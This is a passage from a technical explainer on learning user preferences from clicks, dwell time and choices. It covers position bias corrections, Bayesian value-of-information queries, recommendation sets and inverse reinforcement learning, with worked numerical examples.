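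The reversed list showed that people also respond to relevance. The average position of a click moved from 2.66 to 4.03, so students were looking further down for something useful. They also clicked less relevant results, whose average rank in the judges' ordering worsened from 2.10 with the normal list to 2.45 with the reversed list (p = 0.02). Joachims and colleagues call this "quality-of-context bias", meaning that a click depends on the quality of the other results as well as the one clicked.

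That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate it from a habit of clicking near the top. Reversing the list put the worst results at the top, so that habit alone would have led people to less relevant results. A cleaner test would keep one result in the same place and vary the quality of those around it. The news site could do this by leaving the long article at the top on every visit and randomly placing strong or weak stories below it. If she opens it more often when the other stories are weak, the site should treat those clicks as weaker evidence that she values long reporting.

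### Comparing clicked results with skipped ones

The meaning of a click depends on what else was on the page, so Joachims and colleagues treated each click as a choice among the results a person had probably seen. If someone clicks the first, third and fifth results, the researchers infer that she prefers the third to the second, and the fifth to both the second and the fourth. They infer nothing from the click on the first, because she skipped nothing to reach it.

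In the first phase, 81% of these inferred preferences agreed with the judges, compared with 50% for guessing and 89.5% agreement between judges. In the second phase, agreement was 88% for the normal order, 80% for the swapped order and 83% for the reversed order. These differences were not significant, although the samples were small. Agreement fell from 83% to 78% when the judges assessed the pages themselves instead of the summaries on the results page. A click shows what someone expected to find on a page, and that expectation was sometimes wrong.

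Reversing the results also showed that one rule had only appeared to work. The rule infers that people who click a result but not the next one down prefer the one they clicked. It agreed with the judges 84% of the time in the first phase, but mostly it confirmed Google's own order, which was already good. Someone who always clicked the first result without reading any of them would have produced preferences that were 62% accurate. With the list reversed, the rule's accuracy was 70%.

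Not clicking can be informative too. About 40% of the searches in the second phase led to no click. When a student then reworded the search and clicked a result, the judges preferred that result to the top one from the abandoned search 84% of the time. People almost always look at the top results, so they are unlikely to have missed them by accident.

Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, used the data from those 16 students to test whether clicks could improve a whole ranking. They took the list from the first search on each question and moved everything the student clicked, including results from later searches, to the top. If someone sees A, B, C, D and clicks B and D, the new list is B, D, A, C. They scored both lists by discounted cumulative gain (DCG), which adds up the relevance of the top ten results and gives less weight to lower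 places. The new list scored higher on about 60% of queries and lower on about 10%. Most of the remaining 30% were ties because the clicks had left the order unchanged.

Six improvements for every decline is a good result for such a simple rule, and it held for the swapped and reversed lists as well. Some of the improvement came from the students, who found better results by rewording their searches. The test also shows only that the new list was better than the old one, and it may not have been the list the student would have liked best. Radlinski and Joachims pointed out when they proposed FairPairs that preferences for clicked over skipped results always favor a result lower on the screen over a higher one, so the whole collection can be biased even if each preference is fairly reliable.

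### Weighting clicks by their place on the page

Another approach keeps all the clicks and corrects for how often people look at each place. It usually starts from the position-based model, which assumes that someone clicks an item if she looks at it and finds it relevant, and that its place affects only whether she looks. If e_k is the examination probability of place k and r_d is the probability that she finds item d relevant, then

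P(click on d in place k) = e_k · r_d.

The correction has three steps:

1. The site swaps items between places at random and records how often people click the same item in each. Suppose they click it on 12% of visits when it is first and on 6% when it is fifth.
2. Because r_d is the same in both places, the ratio of the click rates is the ratio of the examination probabilities. People look at the fifth place half as often as the first.
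3. The site divides each click by the examination probability of its place. Relative to a click in first place, a click in fifth place counts twice.

If another article stays in fifth place for 1,000 visits and gets 30 clicks, the site counts them as 60, its estimate of how many the article would have got at the top. The method works on average because the weighted click rate is (e_k · r_d)/e_k = r_d, which does not depend on the place. Researchers call the method inverse propensity scoring because "propensity" is a statistical term for the probability that something gets observed.

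A mistake in step 1 carries through to the result. If people look at fifth place a quarter as often as at first, each click there should count four times, and a site that counts it twice will underrate everything it puts there. The position-based model may also be wrong. It assumes that position affects only whether people look at a result, but someone might read the top two results and click the first because Google put it first. If clicks also depend on the quality of the neighbouring results, r_d isn't a fixed number for each item.

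Large weights make the estimate unstable. In the news example, a reader who values long reporting opens the long article and stays to read it in 60% of her visits when it is at the top and 4% when it is near the bottom, so the site gives each such read near the bottom a weight of 15. The weighted estimate is right on average, since 15 × 4% is 60%, but it depends on very few events. The site would need 36 times as many visits with the article near the bottom to estimate her rate as precisely as it could with the article at the top.

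The usual remedy is to cap the weights. Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, multiply each click by

max(τ, e₁) / max(τ, e_k),

with τ set at 0.1. If people always look at the top, this limits the weight to 10. The estimate for the article near the bottom then varies less, but it averages 40% instead of the true 60%. And no weight can help an article that the site never shows, because it has no clicks to multiply.

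The weight of 15 makes up for the visits on which the reader would have opened the article if she had looked. It doesn't mean that one opening near the bottom is 15 times as strong a sign of her tastes. A system that updates a belief about one person can instead include the examination probability in its response model.

### Why the swaps are necessary

A site might hope to skip the random swaps and let a large enough model work out the effect of position from ordinary logs. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025), in *Unidentified and Confounded?*, show when this is impossible. They study the two-tower model, a common design in industry, in which one neural network estimates an item's relevance, γ_d, and another estimates the effect of its place, θ_k. The model adds the two and turns the total into a probability:

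P(click) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_k + γ_d)).

If an item only ever appears in one place, adding any amount to θ_k and subtracting the same amount from γ_d leaves the predicted clicks unchanged. Suppose article A is always first and people click it on 12% of visits, while B is always second and people click it on 6%. B may be less appealing, or people may look at second place less, and we can't tell which from any number of visits with the same order.

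Showing A in both places would settle it. Shared items only need to link all the places in a chain. For example, one item could appear in both first and second place, and another in both second and third. Showing similar items in different places can also link those places approximately, provided that the estimate of relevance changes smoothly with the items' features.

Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke also examined why two-tower models in earlier research got worse as the rankings that produced the clicks got better. They found that a good ranking does no harm if the model describes users' behaviour correctly. If the model is wrong, and its errors are larger for the kinds of item that usually appear near the top, a good ranking can magnify those errors. Reweighting the data so that each item counted more evenly across positions in the ranking reduced the problem in their simulations.

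### Tests on Baidu's search logs

For years, researchers mostly tested these corrections on simulated clicks, generated by the same sort of model that the corrections assume. A dataset from Baidu, the Chinese search engine, allowed a harder test. It covers more than 1.2 billion search sessions from April 2022 and includes expert ratings of nearly 400,000 query-document pairs. The researchers who released it found that four standard corrections did no better overall than training on raw clicks.

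Hager, Deffayet and colleagues had reasons to doubt that result. The original team had used a ready-made estimate of position bias instead of measuring it on Baidu's data, and over 20% of the documents were placeholders. A random order scored higher than all the original models. So they cleaned the data, made a new estimate of position bias and trained new models on about 1.8 million sessions. They tested whether the models ranked documents in line with the experts' ratings for 6,985 queries.

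The corrections consistently improved predictions of what users would click, but they didn't consistently improve the rankings. In small models that took ready-made descriptions of each document as input, inverse weighting sometimes helped a little and sometimes hurt significantly. The researchers also trained a full language model with each method. When they trained on one result at a time, the models scored a DCG of 7.25 with raw clicks, 6.30 with inverse weighting and 7.46 with the two-tower method. Training on whole lists of results raised the raw-click score to 8.48, and inverse weighting lowered it to 7.45. Whether the researchers trained on single results or whole lists therefore mattered more than whether they corrected for position. BM25, a decades-old formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query, beat all the small models trained on clicks.

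The researchers think Baidu's users probably had some position bias, because four ways of estimating it gave similar answers. But all four used the same logs, and the researchers suspect that Baidu moved results for its own reasons rather than at random. If Baidu moved a result up when it became more relevant, some of the extra clicks it got there would be due to relevance, and all four methods would overestimate the effect of position.

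The test may also have been a poor match for the click data. The models learned from the ten results that users saw, but experts had rated documents from much further down, and only 13% of the rated queries appeared in the training data. Experts may also disagree with users about what is relevant, so a ranking could suit users better and still score worse with experts. That possibility matters most to someone trying to learn what users want. Interleaving the corrected and uncorrected rankings on live searches would compare them by users' choices. The Baidu result is a good reason not to assume that a correction has worked because its formula is sound, though it comes from a single search engine.

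Most companies have even less information to work with. *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank* (2026) notes that practitioners find it hard to tell whether a correction for bias has succeeded. According to *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias in Learning to Rank* (2025), many studies either assume access to unbiased relevance ratings, which are rare in practice, or choose model settings based on performance on clicks that are still affected by position bias.

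For the signals in this section, the main confounders and the most useful checks are these:

| Signal | What else could cause it | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Long time on a page | Length, difficulty, the task, an interruption | Compare with the usual time for similar items and tasks |
| Scrolling a long way | Looking for something that isn't there | See whether a purchase, a booking or a new search follows |
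| Click on a high result | Its place, or trust in the ranking | Show the same item in different places at random |
| Following a link | Weak alternatives or a misleading summary | Vary the neighbouring items, and see whether the person comes straight back |
| No click | Not looking, or finding the answer on the results page | Estimate the examination probability, and see whether the person searches again |

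## Updating a belief and choosing the next change

With a response model, a site can update its belief about a reader after changing a page. It can also work out beforehand whether the change is worth making, by listing her possible reactions and what it would do after each one.

### Updating on a click

Suppose a new reader prefers either long articles or short ones, and the site starts with even odds. The numbers in this example are invented and simpler than the earlier ones. The site can test her by putting a long article in the top slot or the second slot for one visit. She looks at the top slot with probability 0.9 and at the second with probability 0.5. Once she looks at the article, she clicks it with probability 0.6 if she prefers long articles and 0.2 if she prefers short ones.

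As in the position-based model, the chance of a click is the product of the two probabilities. In the top slot it is 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for a reader who prefers long articles and 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for one who prefers short ones.

With only two possibilities, L for long and S for short, Bayes' rule is easiest to use in terms of odds. After a reaction r to a change q,

P(L | r) / P(S | r) = [Pr(r | q, L) / Pr(r | q, S)] · [P(L) / P(S)].

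A click in the top slot multiplies the odds by 0.54/0.18, or 3, which takes the belief in "long" from 0.5 to 0.75. If she doesn't click, the odds change by a factor of 0.46/0.82 and the belief falls to 0.36. The same steps for the second slot give:

| | Top slot | Second slot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click if she prefers long | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| Chance of a click if she prefers short | 0.18 | 0.10 |
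| Overall chance of a click | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Belief in "long" after a click | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Belief in "long" after no click | 0.36 | 0.44 |

As before, a click means the same in both slots, but no click is weaker evidence in the lower one.

### Deciding whether the test is worth making

Suppose that after the test the site must fill her page with one type of article, and that this is worth 1 if it picks the type she prefers and 0 if it doesn't. With no test, either choice has an expected utility of 0.5. The expected value of information is the average improvement on that figure:

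EVOI(q) = Σ_r Pr(r | q) · max_d EU(d, P_r) − max_d EU(d, P).

Here P is the current belief, P_r is the belief after reaction r, and EU(d, P) is the expected utility of decision d, averaged over the utility functions the user might have. Pr(r | q) is the overall chance of reaction r.

In the top slot, she clicks with probability 0.36, and the site then picks long and is right with probability 0.75. If she doesn't click, it picks short and is right with probability 0.64. Its overall chance of being right is 0.36 × 0.75 + 0.64 × 0.64 = 0.68, which is 0.18 higher than without the test. In the second slot the overall chance is 0.20 × 0.75 + 0.80 × 0.56 = 0.60, a gain of 0.10. The test also gives her a worse page for one visit. If that harm equals 0.12 on the same scale, only the top slot is worth testing in. With these click rates the gain is always 0.2 times the probability that she looks at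 the slot, so the site should test only in slots she looks at more than 60% of the time.

The inconvenience of a test and the value of what the site learns from it have to be measured on the same scale. If the site will keep its choice of article type for a month of visits, choosing correctly is worth much more than avoiding inconvenience in one visit, so a test in the second slot could be worthwhile too.

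The site can also use the formula to decide when to stop testing, and here it stops after one visit whether or not she clicks. If she clicks in the top slot, a second test there is worth nothing, because even if she didn't click the second time, the belief would fall only from 0.75 to 0.63 and the site would still pick long. If she doesn't click the first time, a second test is worth about 0.08, which is too little to justify running it.

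### Using the wrong slot's probabilities

A site that hasn't estimated how often people look at each slot might use the top slot's probabilities for a test in the second. It would then value the test at 0.18 instead of 0.10 and run it although it isn't worth running. The mistake changes the site's belief after one visit only slightly. A click still takes the belief to 0.75. No click takes it to 0.36 instead of 0.44, and the site picks short at either value.

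Using the top slot's click probabilities for articles in the second slot causes a larger error as visits accumulate. A reader who prefers long articles clicks on them in about three visits in ten when they are in the second slot. If visits are independent, three clicks in ten visits should give the site a belief of 0.82 that she prefers long articles. With the top slot's probabilities, the site arrives at 0.32 instead, because it expects a click rate of 54% from readers who prefer long articles and 18% from those who prefer short ones, and her 30% is closer to 18%. After 30 clicks in 100 visits, it would put the chance that she prefers long articles below 0.1%.

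### Adding dwell time

To use dwell time, the site extends the reaction from a click to a click followed by a stay of length t. The response model then has three factors:

Pr(click, t | q, u) = e · c_u · f(t | q, u).

The first is the slot's examination probability, the second is the probability that a user with utility function u clicks after looking, and the third is the distribution of her time on the page after clicking. The third depends on q because it has to account for the article's length.

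Suppose readers who click the long article stay more than five minutes with probability 0.7 if they prefer long articles and 0.2 if they prefer short ones. A click followed by a long stay multiplies the odds that the reader prefers long articles by 3 × 3.5 = 10.5 and takes the belief to 0.91. A click followed by a short stay takes it only to 0.53, so the site can now distinguish readers who are interested in long articles from those who clicked out of curiosity.

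Yet the test in the top slot is still worth 0.18. The site picks long articles after a click whether she stayed for a long or short time, so measuring her stay doesn't change its choice. If readers who prefer long articles stayed with probability 0.8 instead of 0.7, a short stay would lower the belief to 0.43. The site would then switch to short articles, and the value of the test would rise to about 0.20.

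### Where looking one step ahead fails

EVOI as defined above assumes that the site makes its final choice straight after the next reaction, so it leaves out the value of a reaction that would matter only in combination with a later one. In the example, a second test after a click had an EVOI of zero, although two visits in a row without a click would lower the belief from 0.75 to 0.49 and change the choice. Leaving out this value causes only a tiny loss in the example, but Boutilier constructed a problem in which the loss is large.

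The system chooses among seven decisions. The safe one always leads to an outcome the user values at about 0.75. The other six outcomes form a ring, and each of the six risky decisions leads with equal probability to one of two neighbours on it. Decision 1 leads to outcome 1 or 2, decision 2 to 2 or 3, and so on round to decision 6, which leads to 6 or 1. The user values one neighbouring pair at about 0.95 each and the other four outcomes at about 0.05 each. At the start, the system has this information but not which pair it is, so each risky decision has an expected value of only about 0.35.

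Suppose the system asks whether she values outcome 2 highly, and she says yes. Her favourite pair must then be outcomes 1 and 2 or outcomes 2 and 3. Decision 1 leads half the time to outcome 2, worth 0.95, and half the time to outcome 1, which is equally likely to be worth 0.95 or 0.05. Its expected utility is about 0.725, just below that of the safe option. If she says no, the best risky decision is worth about 0.5. Neither answer changes the decision, nor would an answer about any other outcome on the ring. A system using a one-step rule therefore asks nothing and recommends the safe option.

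A second question would have been worth asking. After the first yes, either answer to a question about outcome 1 would show which pair she likes, and the matching decision is worth about 0.95. If she answers without error, two or three well-chosen questions always identify the pair. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 for each question, so the system would lose at most 0.06 to gain 0.20.

### Planning several queries

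Boutilier's solution is to plan the whole sequence as a partially observable Markov decision process in which the hidden part, the user's utility function, never changes. At each step the system either makes its final decision, which ends the process, or makes a query at cost c(q) and updates its belief. The most it can expect to achieve from a belief P is

V(P) = max { max_d EU(d, P), max_q [ −c(q) + γ Σ_r Pr(r | q) · V(P_r) ] },

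where γ discounts later rewards, as before. The one-step rule values each new belief by the best immediate decision. Here V(P_r) also counts the further queries that the system could make from that belief. The system stops when deciding now is worth at least as much as any query.

Solving this equation is hard. A belief is a probability density over every possible combination of utilities. When answers can be wrong, each answer splits every piece of that density in two, so a belief that starts as a single piece can have more than a million after twenty answers. The system has to drop the pieces with little weight or fit a simpler density. V also has no convenient formula, so Boutilier approximated it with quadratic functions trained on randomly chosen beliefs. On a 2002 desktop computer, training took more than three hours for a problem with four outcomes and six decisions. For one with 20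 outcomes and 30 decisions, each of 240,000 updates took 0.57 seconds, or about 38 hours in total. The system trains in advance, so choosing a query during the conversation takes only a few hundredths of a second.

The resulting policies usually asked few questions, but they often got stuck in loops or asked pointless ones. Boutilier blames the rough approximation. The problem may also come partly from a shortcut in the method, which takes the value of a query under a mixed belief to be the weighted average of its values under each component. That average is generally too high, because it is calculated as if the system could choose the best next step for each component separately, when it doesn't know which component is true. In the seven-outcome problem, for example, each component on its own is worth 0.95, since it specifies the favourite pair. The system can't get 0.95 from the mixture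 until it has asked some questions, each of which carries a penalty.

The assumption that the utility function stays the same may also be wrong for changes to an interface. A reader who sees long articles at the top for several weeks might come to like them, and the test would then have changed the preference it was meant to measure. Boutilier lists utility functions that change over time as an open problem.

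### When the best page to show is also the best test

The one-step rule fails in the seven-outcome problem partly because each question is about a single outcome. Suppose the system instead offers the user a choice between the safe option and decision 1. She takes decision 1 if her favourite pair is outcomes 1 and 2, which has probability 1/6, and otherwise takes the safe option. The average utility rises from 0.75 to about 0.783, so the offer has a one-step value of about 0.033, more than the 0.02 deducted for making it. If people choose without error, adding any option that the user might prefer to the current favourite always has some one-step value.

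A page of recommendations is an offer of this kind. The site shows a few items, the user picks one, and her choice is evidence of her preferences. In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that, under certain assumptions, the best set to recommend is also the best set to query with, so the site doesn't have to choose between showing items the user is likely to enjoy and showing items that would reveal the most about her. Their short summary, *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (2011), also covers systems that are given only the set of possible utility functions, without probabilities, and try to limit the worst case.

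A set S of k items has one value as a recommendation and another as a query. As a recommendation, it gives the user the item she picks:

EUS(S) = Σ_x Pr(x | S) · EU(x, P_x),

where Pr(x | S) is the chance that she picks x, and P_x is the belief after she does. As a query, it lets the system learn from her pick and then give her the best item y in the whole catalogue:

EPU(S) = Σ_x Pr(x | S) · max_y EU(y, P_x).

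EPU is never smaller than EUS, because the system could always give the user the item she picked. The expected value of information is EPU minus the value of the best decision without a query.

For example, suppose the news site has three articles for the reader who is equally likely to prefer long or short ones, and that their values to her are as follows:

| | If she prefers long | If she prefers short | Average |
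|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| Essay | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| News brief | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

The investigation and the essay have the highest averages, but they make a poor pair. Both kinds of reader pick the investigation, so the pick doesn't reveal the reader's type, and the pair is worth only 0.625. A choice between the essay and the brief does reveal her type. That pair is worth 0.95 as a recommendation but 1 as a query, because the site can then give the investigation to anyone who picks the essay. The investigation and the brief are worth 1 both as a recommendation and as a query.

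The proof generalises the step from the essay to the investigation:

1. Take any set S. For each item that the user might pick, find the best item in the catalogue given that pick. These items form a new set, T(S). If S is the essay and the brief, T(S) is the investigation and the brief.
2. As a recommendation, T(S) is worth at least as much as S is as a query. After the query S, the system gives each user one item from T(S). If it recommends T(S) instead, she can choose that item or any other in the set, and someone who chooses without error will do at least as well.
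3. Let S* be the best set of k items to recommend. For any other set S of that size,

EPU(S) ≤ EUS(T(S)) ≤ EUS(S*) ≤ EPU(S*).

So no set is a better query than S*. Queries also never need to include imaginary items, since T(S) contains only real ones. This suits implicit queries, because a site can only record choices among items it has.

The theorem also saves computing time, because EUS is easier to maximise than EPU. In Viappiani and Boutilier's tests on a catalogue of 506 items, finding the best query directly took two weeks, while finding the best recommendation set took two days. Repeating step 1 until the set stops changing took 0.05 seconds, but it can settle on a set that isn't the best. For example, if it starts from the single item with the highest expected utility, it never adds another.

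### How far the result extends

Whether the theorem holds depends on the kind of mistakes users make. *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2020) gives full proofs for two models of error. In one, the user picks each inferior item with the same small probability, however bad it is. Under this model, the theorem holds if the site may show any number of items up to k. It can fail if the site must show exactly k, because T(S) may be smaller than S, and each item added to reach k gives the user another chance to make a mistake.

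In the other model, which has the same form as Bradley–Terry for a choice between two items, mistakes are more likely when items are close in value:

Pr(x | S) = e^(λu(x)) / Σ_y e^(λu(y)).

A larger λ means fewer mistakes. Under this model the best recommendation set may not be the best query, but it falls short by at most

(1/λ) · W((k − 1)/e),

where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z) · e^W(z) = z. The shortfall has a limit because people rarely make costly mistakes, and their frequent mistakes cost little. With λ = 3, someone choosing between items worth 1 and 0 picks the worse one about 5% of the time and loses 0.05 on average. Between items worth 1 and 0.99 she is wrong almost half the time but loses only 0.005. Items worth 0.66 and 0.33 cost her more than either, about 0.09. With λ = 5, the guaranteed limit is 0.056 for two items, which is reassuring on a scale from 0 to 1.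 For ten items it is 0.22, which would allow a rather poor query, though this is a worst case.

In both models, the user's choice depends only on her utilities, not on where the options appear. Suppose the reader takes whatever is in the top slot 80% of the time and compares the two articles only 20% of the time. A page with the investigation above the brief is then worth an average of 0.7 to her, instead of the 1 it would be worth if she always compared them. If the site also has a picture story worth 0.75 to either kind of reader, putting it above the investigation raises the average to 0.775, but a site that ignored position effects would still show the investigation and the brief.

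The proof can cover some position effects if the site optimises the order as well as the items. If the places she looks at don't depend on what is there, and she picks the best item she sees, then step 1 can put each replacement in the same place as the item it replaces, and step 2 still works. Step 2 fails if her attention depends on the items, as when she stops reading after finding something good enough.

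The theorem also assumes that she picks something. On a real page she can leave without clicking, and then the site learns something but she gets nothing. A site with one slot to fill therefore does have to choose between pleasing her now and learning about her. The flood story is a good recommendation because 95% of readers open it, but it is useless as a test of her taste. The long article in the top slot has only a 36% chance of a click, but its value as a test is 0.18.

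The theorem also concerns a single query followed by a final decision. The set it identifies as best for that query might not be the best start to a longer series.

### Large catalogues

The experiments described in this section, both Boutilier and Viappiani's and those on the three newer methods below, used simulated users rather than people. They also all used direct queries, such as "which of these do you prefer?", so their results are more relevant to how to choose a query than to how well a system can interpret someone's behaviour.

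A catalogue of a million items contains about 500 billion possible pairs, far too many to evaluate one by one. Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-Based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, avoid this by treating each item as a point in a space of numerical attributes. Their method works in three steps:

1. It draws a sample of possible utility functions from the current belief and starts with a set of imaginary items, which can be anywhere in the space.
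2. It moves the items a little at a time in whichever direction most increases the expected value of information.
3. For each imaginary item that the user might pick, it finds the real item that would then be the best recommendation, and puts these real items in the query.

The last step is Viappiani and Boutilier's T. Because of their theorem, we can expect this step to improve the query or do little harm.

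Two versions of the new method took about one second and three seconds to choose a pair from a million Goodreads books. An older method that adds one item at a time took 0.8 seconds with 100 sampled utility functions and 4.3 seconds with 500. To choose a set of five books, the older method took 17.6 seconds, while the new versions still took about one and three. The new method is therefore faster only on the largest problems.

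The new method's questions were not consistently better than those of other methods. Vendrov and colleagues measured regret, the utility that a user loses because the system recommends something other than her favourite item. On artificial data, one version of the new method needed five questions to cut regret by about 90%, and the older methods needed seven. On film ratings, that version needed six, while a simple rule needed five. The rule draws two utility functions at random from the belief and asks the user to choose between the films with the highest utility under each. On the Goodreads data, the new method's first questions had a lower expected value than those of the other methods (0.076 against 0.089).

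The film data also shows the weakness of looking only one step ahead. An exhaustive search for the pair with the highest one-step value reduced regret fastest over the first two questions, but then lost its lead and needed six questions to reach the same point. These tests also favoured the methods, because the simulated users answered according to the type of response model that Vendrov and colleagues assume. If real users' choices depended on an item's position or description, they could mislead the system, as in the wrong-slot example. Vendrov and colleagues leave studies with real users to future work.

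### Learning the response model from past sessions

A system may be able to choose queries without writing down a belief at all. Martin, Boutilier and colleagues (2024), in *Model-Free Preference Elicitation*, train a neural network on records of past sessions to make two predictions. Given the questions and answers so far, it predicts how the user will answer each possible next question. It also predicts how much she will value the item that the system eventually recommends. If h is the history so far and h + (q, r) is the history after one more question and answer, then

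EVOI(q) = Σ_r Pr(r | h, q) · EU(h + (q, r)) − EU(h).

The calculation is the same as before, except that the network supplies the probabilities and utilities that would otherwise come from Bayes' rule. For an interface, the history could contain page layouts and clicks. If the site varied its layouts enough, the network might then learn position effects that a designer left out of a hand-built response model.

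Martin and colleagues tested the idea on simulated users built from film ratings and Amazon reviews of music. The system asked up to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user liked science fiction, and the user had a 10% chance of ending the session at each one. With the same amount of planning, the learned version usually led to better recommendations than a version that updated an explicit belief, and it was faster.

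They also had the system plan several questions ahead. Searching every sequence of questions was too slow beyond one step, except on the smallest dataset, which had 18 film genres to ask about. On the larger datasets they used Monte Carlo tree search, which tries only promising sequences. It was sometimes faster than the full one-step search but led to less useful recommendations. So more than twenty years after Boutilier's paper, planning ahead still takes a lot of computation, even though the learned model reduces the amount needed for each step.

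The training sessions in these experiments used questions chosen at random. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that the records of a working system would cover fewer of the possible questions. The method also needs a measure of how much each past user valued her recommendation, either from a survey or from a stand-in such as engagement. If the site uses engagement, the system will choose changes that help it increase engagement, whether or not users are happy with the result.

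### Using what other people prefer

A system has little information about a new user, but it can infer some of their preferences from other people's. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to AI assistants. Someone who asks about a headache might want a detailed clinical answer or brief reassurance. Each task in the paper's tests involves 20 to 30 such preferences, but a typical user cares about only two to four of them.

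Their method, Pep, first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It represents each new user by a hidden variable, z, that links all her preferences, and updates its belief about z by Bayes' rule after each answer. If she turns out to want formal definitions, for instance, Pep also raises its estimate that she wants a structured answer. In one version, it chooses the question with the highest information gain, which is the expected fall in its uncertainty about z:

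I(q) = H(z) − Σ_r Pr(r | q) · H(z | r),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is.

Unlike EVOI, information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty, whether or not it changes a decision. In the news example, a second test after a click in the top slot has positive information gain but zero one-step EVOI. A system that chooses questions by information gain would therefore keep asking in Boutilier's seven-outcome problem. It can also waste questions on details that don't affect what it does.

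Bose and colleagues tested Pep on medical, mathematical, social and commonsense questions. Simulated users answered five questions each, and a language model judged how well the final response suited the user's profile. On a scale where a generic response scores 0 and a response based on the full profile scores 100, Pep scored 77 to 87, depending on the subject. A language model trained by reinforcement learning to ask useful questions scored 55 to 76. On the mathematical problems, the trained model asked every user the same questions regardless of their answers.

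With no questions asked, a response based on the average preferences of other users scored between 72 and 82, and asking five questions added only four to six points. Choosing the questions well accounts for a small part of that gain. With Pep's learned links between preferences, five random questions closed 21% of the remaining distance to the user's true profile, and five well-chosen ones closed 24%, which reduced the number of questions needed by about one per user. Without those links, the system's estimate stayed close to the population average even after five or six answers.

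A news site would find it harder to learn such links. Bose and colleagues had complete profiles of the users in their training data, but a news site has only a partial record of each reader's clicks, collected on pages that its own ranking arranged.

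## Changing incentives and watching a whole course of action

Each test described so far ended in a single reaction, such as a click or an answer. But people take many steps only because of where they lead, so a site may have to interpret a reader's whole route to find out what she values. Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to do this. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives rewards and learns a policy that maximizes them, while in the inverse problem it starts with someone's policy and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

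### Why one policy fits many reward functions

Suppose a reader always goes from the front page to an index page, opens a long article from there, and then leaves. Let x be the reward she gets from the index page and y the reward from the article, and let leaving be worth 0. If she plans well, opening the article shows that y is at least 0, and visiting the index page shows that x + γy is at least 0. With γ = 0.9, x could be anything from −0.9y upwards, and further visits by the same route add no new inequalities.

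The site can narrow down how much she values each page by adding a direct link from the front page to the article. If she takes it, then y ≥ x + 0.9y, so the index page is worth at most a tenth as much to her as the article. If she still goes through the index page, it is worth at least a tenth as much.

Ng and Russell gave the general form of these inequalities in 2000. If someone's policy π is the best one for her, then for every action a,

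(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹ R ≥ 0.

Here R lists the reward of every state, P_π and P_a are matrices of the probabilities of moving from one state to another under her policy and under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the state values V^π, which count later rewards as well as immediate ones. Each line of the formula therefore means that her chosen action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those a would have led to.

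A reward function that gives every state the same reward always satisfies the formula, because it makes no difference where she goes. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish this problem from two others. One is that adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what someone does. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same behaviour as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Changing the environment can't resolve this problem or the first one. The other is that a single environment may give the person no reason to reveal what she prefers, as with the index page. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, and new environments can remove it.

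### Learning from the response to an incentive

Zhang and Parkes's active indirect elicitation changes the rewards instead of the links. Their interested party, say an online retailer, knows how a customer can move around its site but not what she values there. It wants her to follow a target policy, π_T, and can attach an incentive Δ(s) to each state. The incentives can't be negative, and their expected discounted total under the target policy can't exceed a budget. Zhang and Parkes use the following procedure:

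1. The retailer observes the customer's current policy and writes down the inequalities that it implies for her reward function, R. It also assumes that no reward is larger than some limit, R_max.
2. It guesses a reward function, R̂, that satisfies all the inequalities so far. The guess must come with an affordable incentive, Δ̂, that would make the target policy her best one by a margin of at least ε if the guess were right.
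3. It offers her that incentive and observes her new policy, π′.
4. If π′ is the target policy, the retailer stops. Otherwise the guess was wrong, and the retailer adds the inequalities (P_π′ − P_a)(I − γP_π′)⁻¹(R + Δ̂) ≥ 0 for every action a.
5. It goes back to step 2. If no guess satisfies everything, the retailer concludes that it can't produce the behaviour within its budget.

The inequalities in step 4 remain linear because the retailer chose Δ̂, so R is the only unknown. The answer to a direct query usually gives one such inequality, while a full policy for a site with 100 pages and five actions on each gives 400.

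The simplest case has only one unknown. Suppose the retailer wants a customer to review what she buys, and assumes the effort of writing a review costs her between 0 and 16 points. It guesses 8 and offers 8 points, leaving aside the small margin. She doesn't write a review, so her cost exceeds 8. The retailer then offers 12, the middle of the remaining range, and she writes one, so her cost lies between 8 and 12. For a more precise estimate, the retailer could offer 10 next, and then 9 or 11. Each offer halves the range, so four offers would narrow 16 points to 1.

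Zhang and Parkes's algorithm, however, stops at the offer of 12 because the customer is now doing what the retailer wanted. If her true cost is 9, the retailer keeps paying 12, since Zhang and Parkes drop the requirement to find the cheapest incentive when the rewards are unknown. The retailer therefore learns only enough about the customer to get the behavior it wants.

Incentives are never negative, so the customer can't do worse than she would have without them if she plans well. But Zhang and Parkes also propose a more general version called environment design, in which the interested party can change which actions are available or where they lead. The same cycle of guessing and observing works if the changes take effect as intended. Under this version, a retailer could get its reviews by making it harder to leave the page without writing one, which would leave the customer worse off.

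### How many offers it takes

Zhang and Parkes state that the algorithm always ends after a finite number of rounds, however the retailer makes its guesses. They omit the proof for lack of space but indicate how it works. Because each incentive would produce the target policy with some margin to spare, it would also work for any reward function close enough to the guess. So if the customer responds differently, the retailer can rule out a small cube of reward functions around the guess, with sides of length

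δ = ε(1 − γ)/(2γ).

Only a finite number of these cubes fit into the space of possible reward functions. With 100 states, R_max = 10, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that number is about 1,800 to the power of 100.

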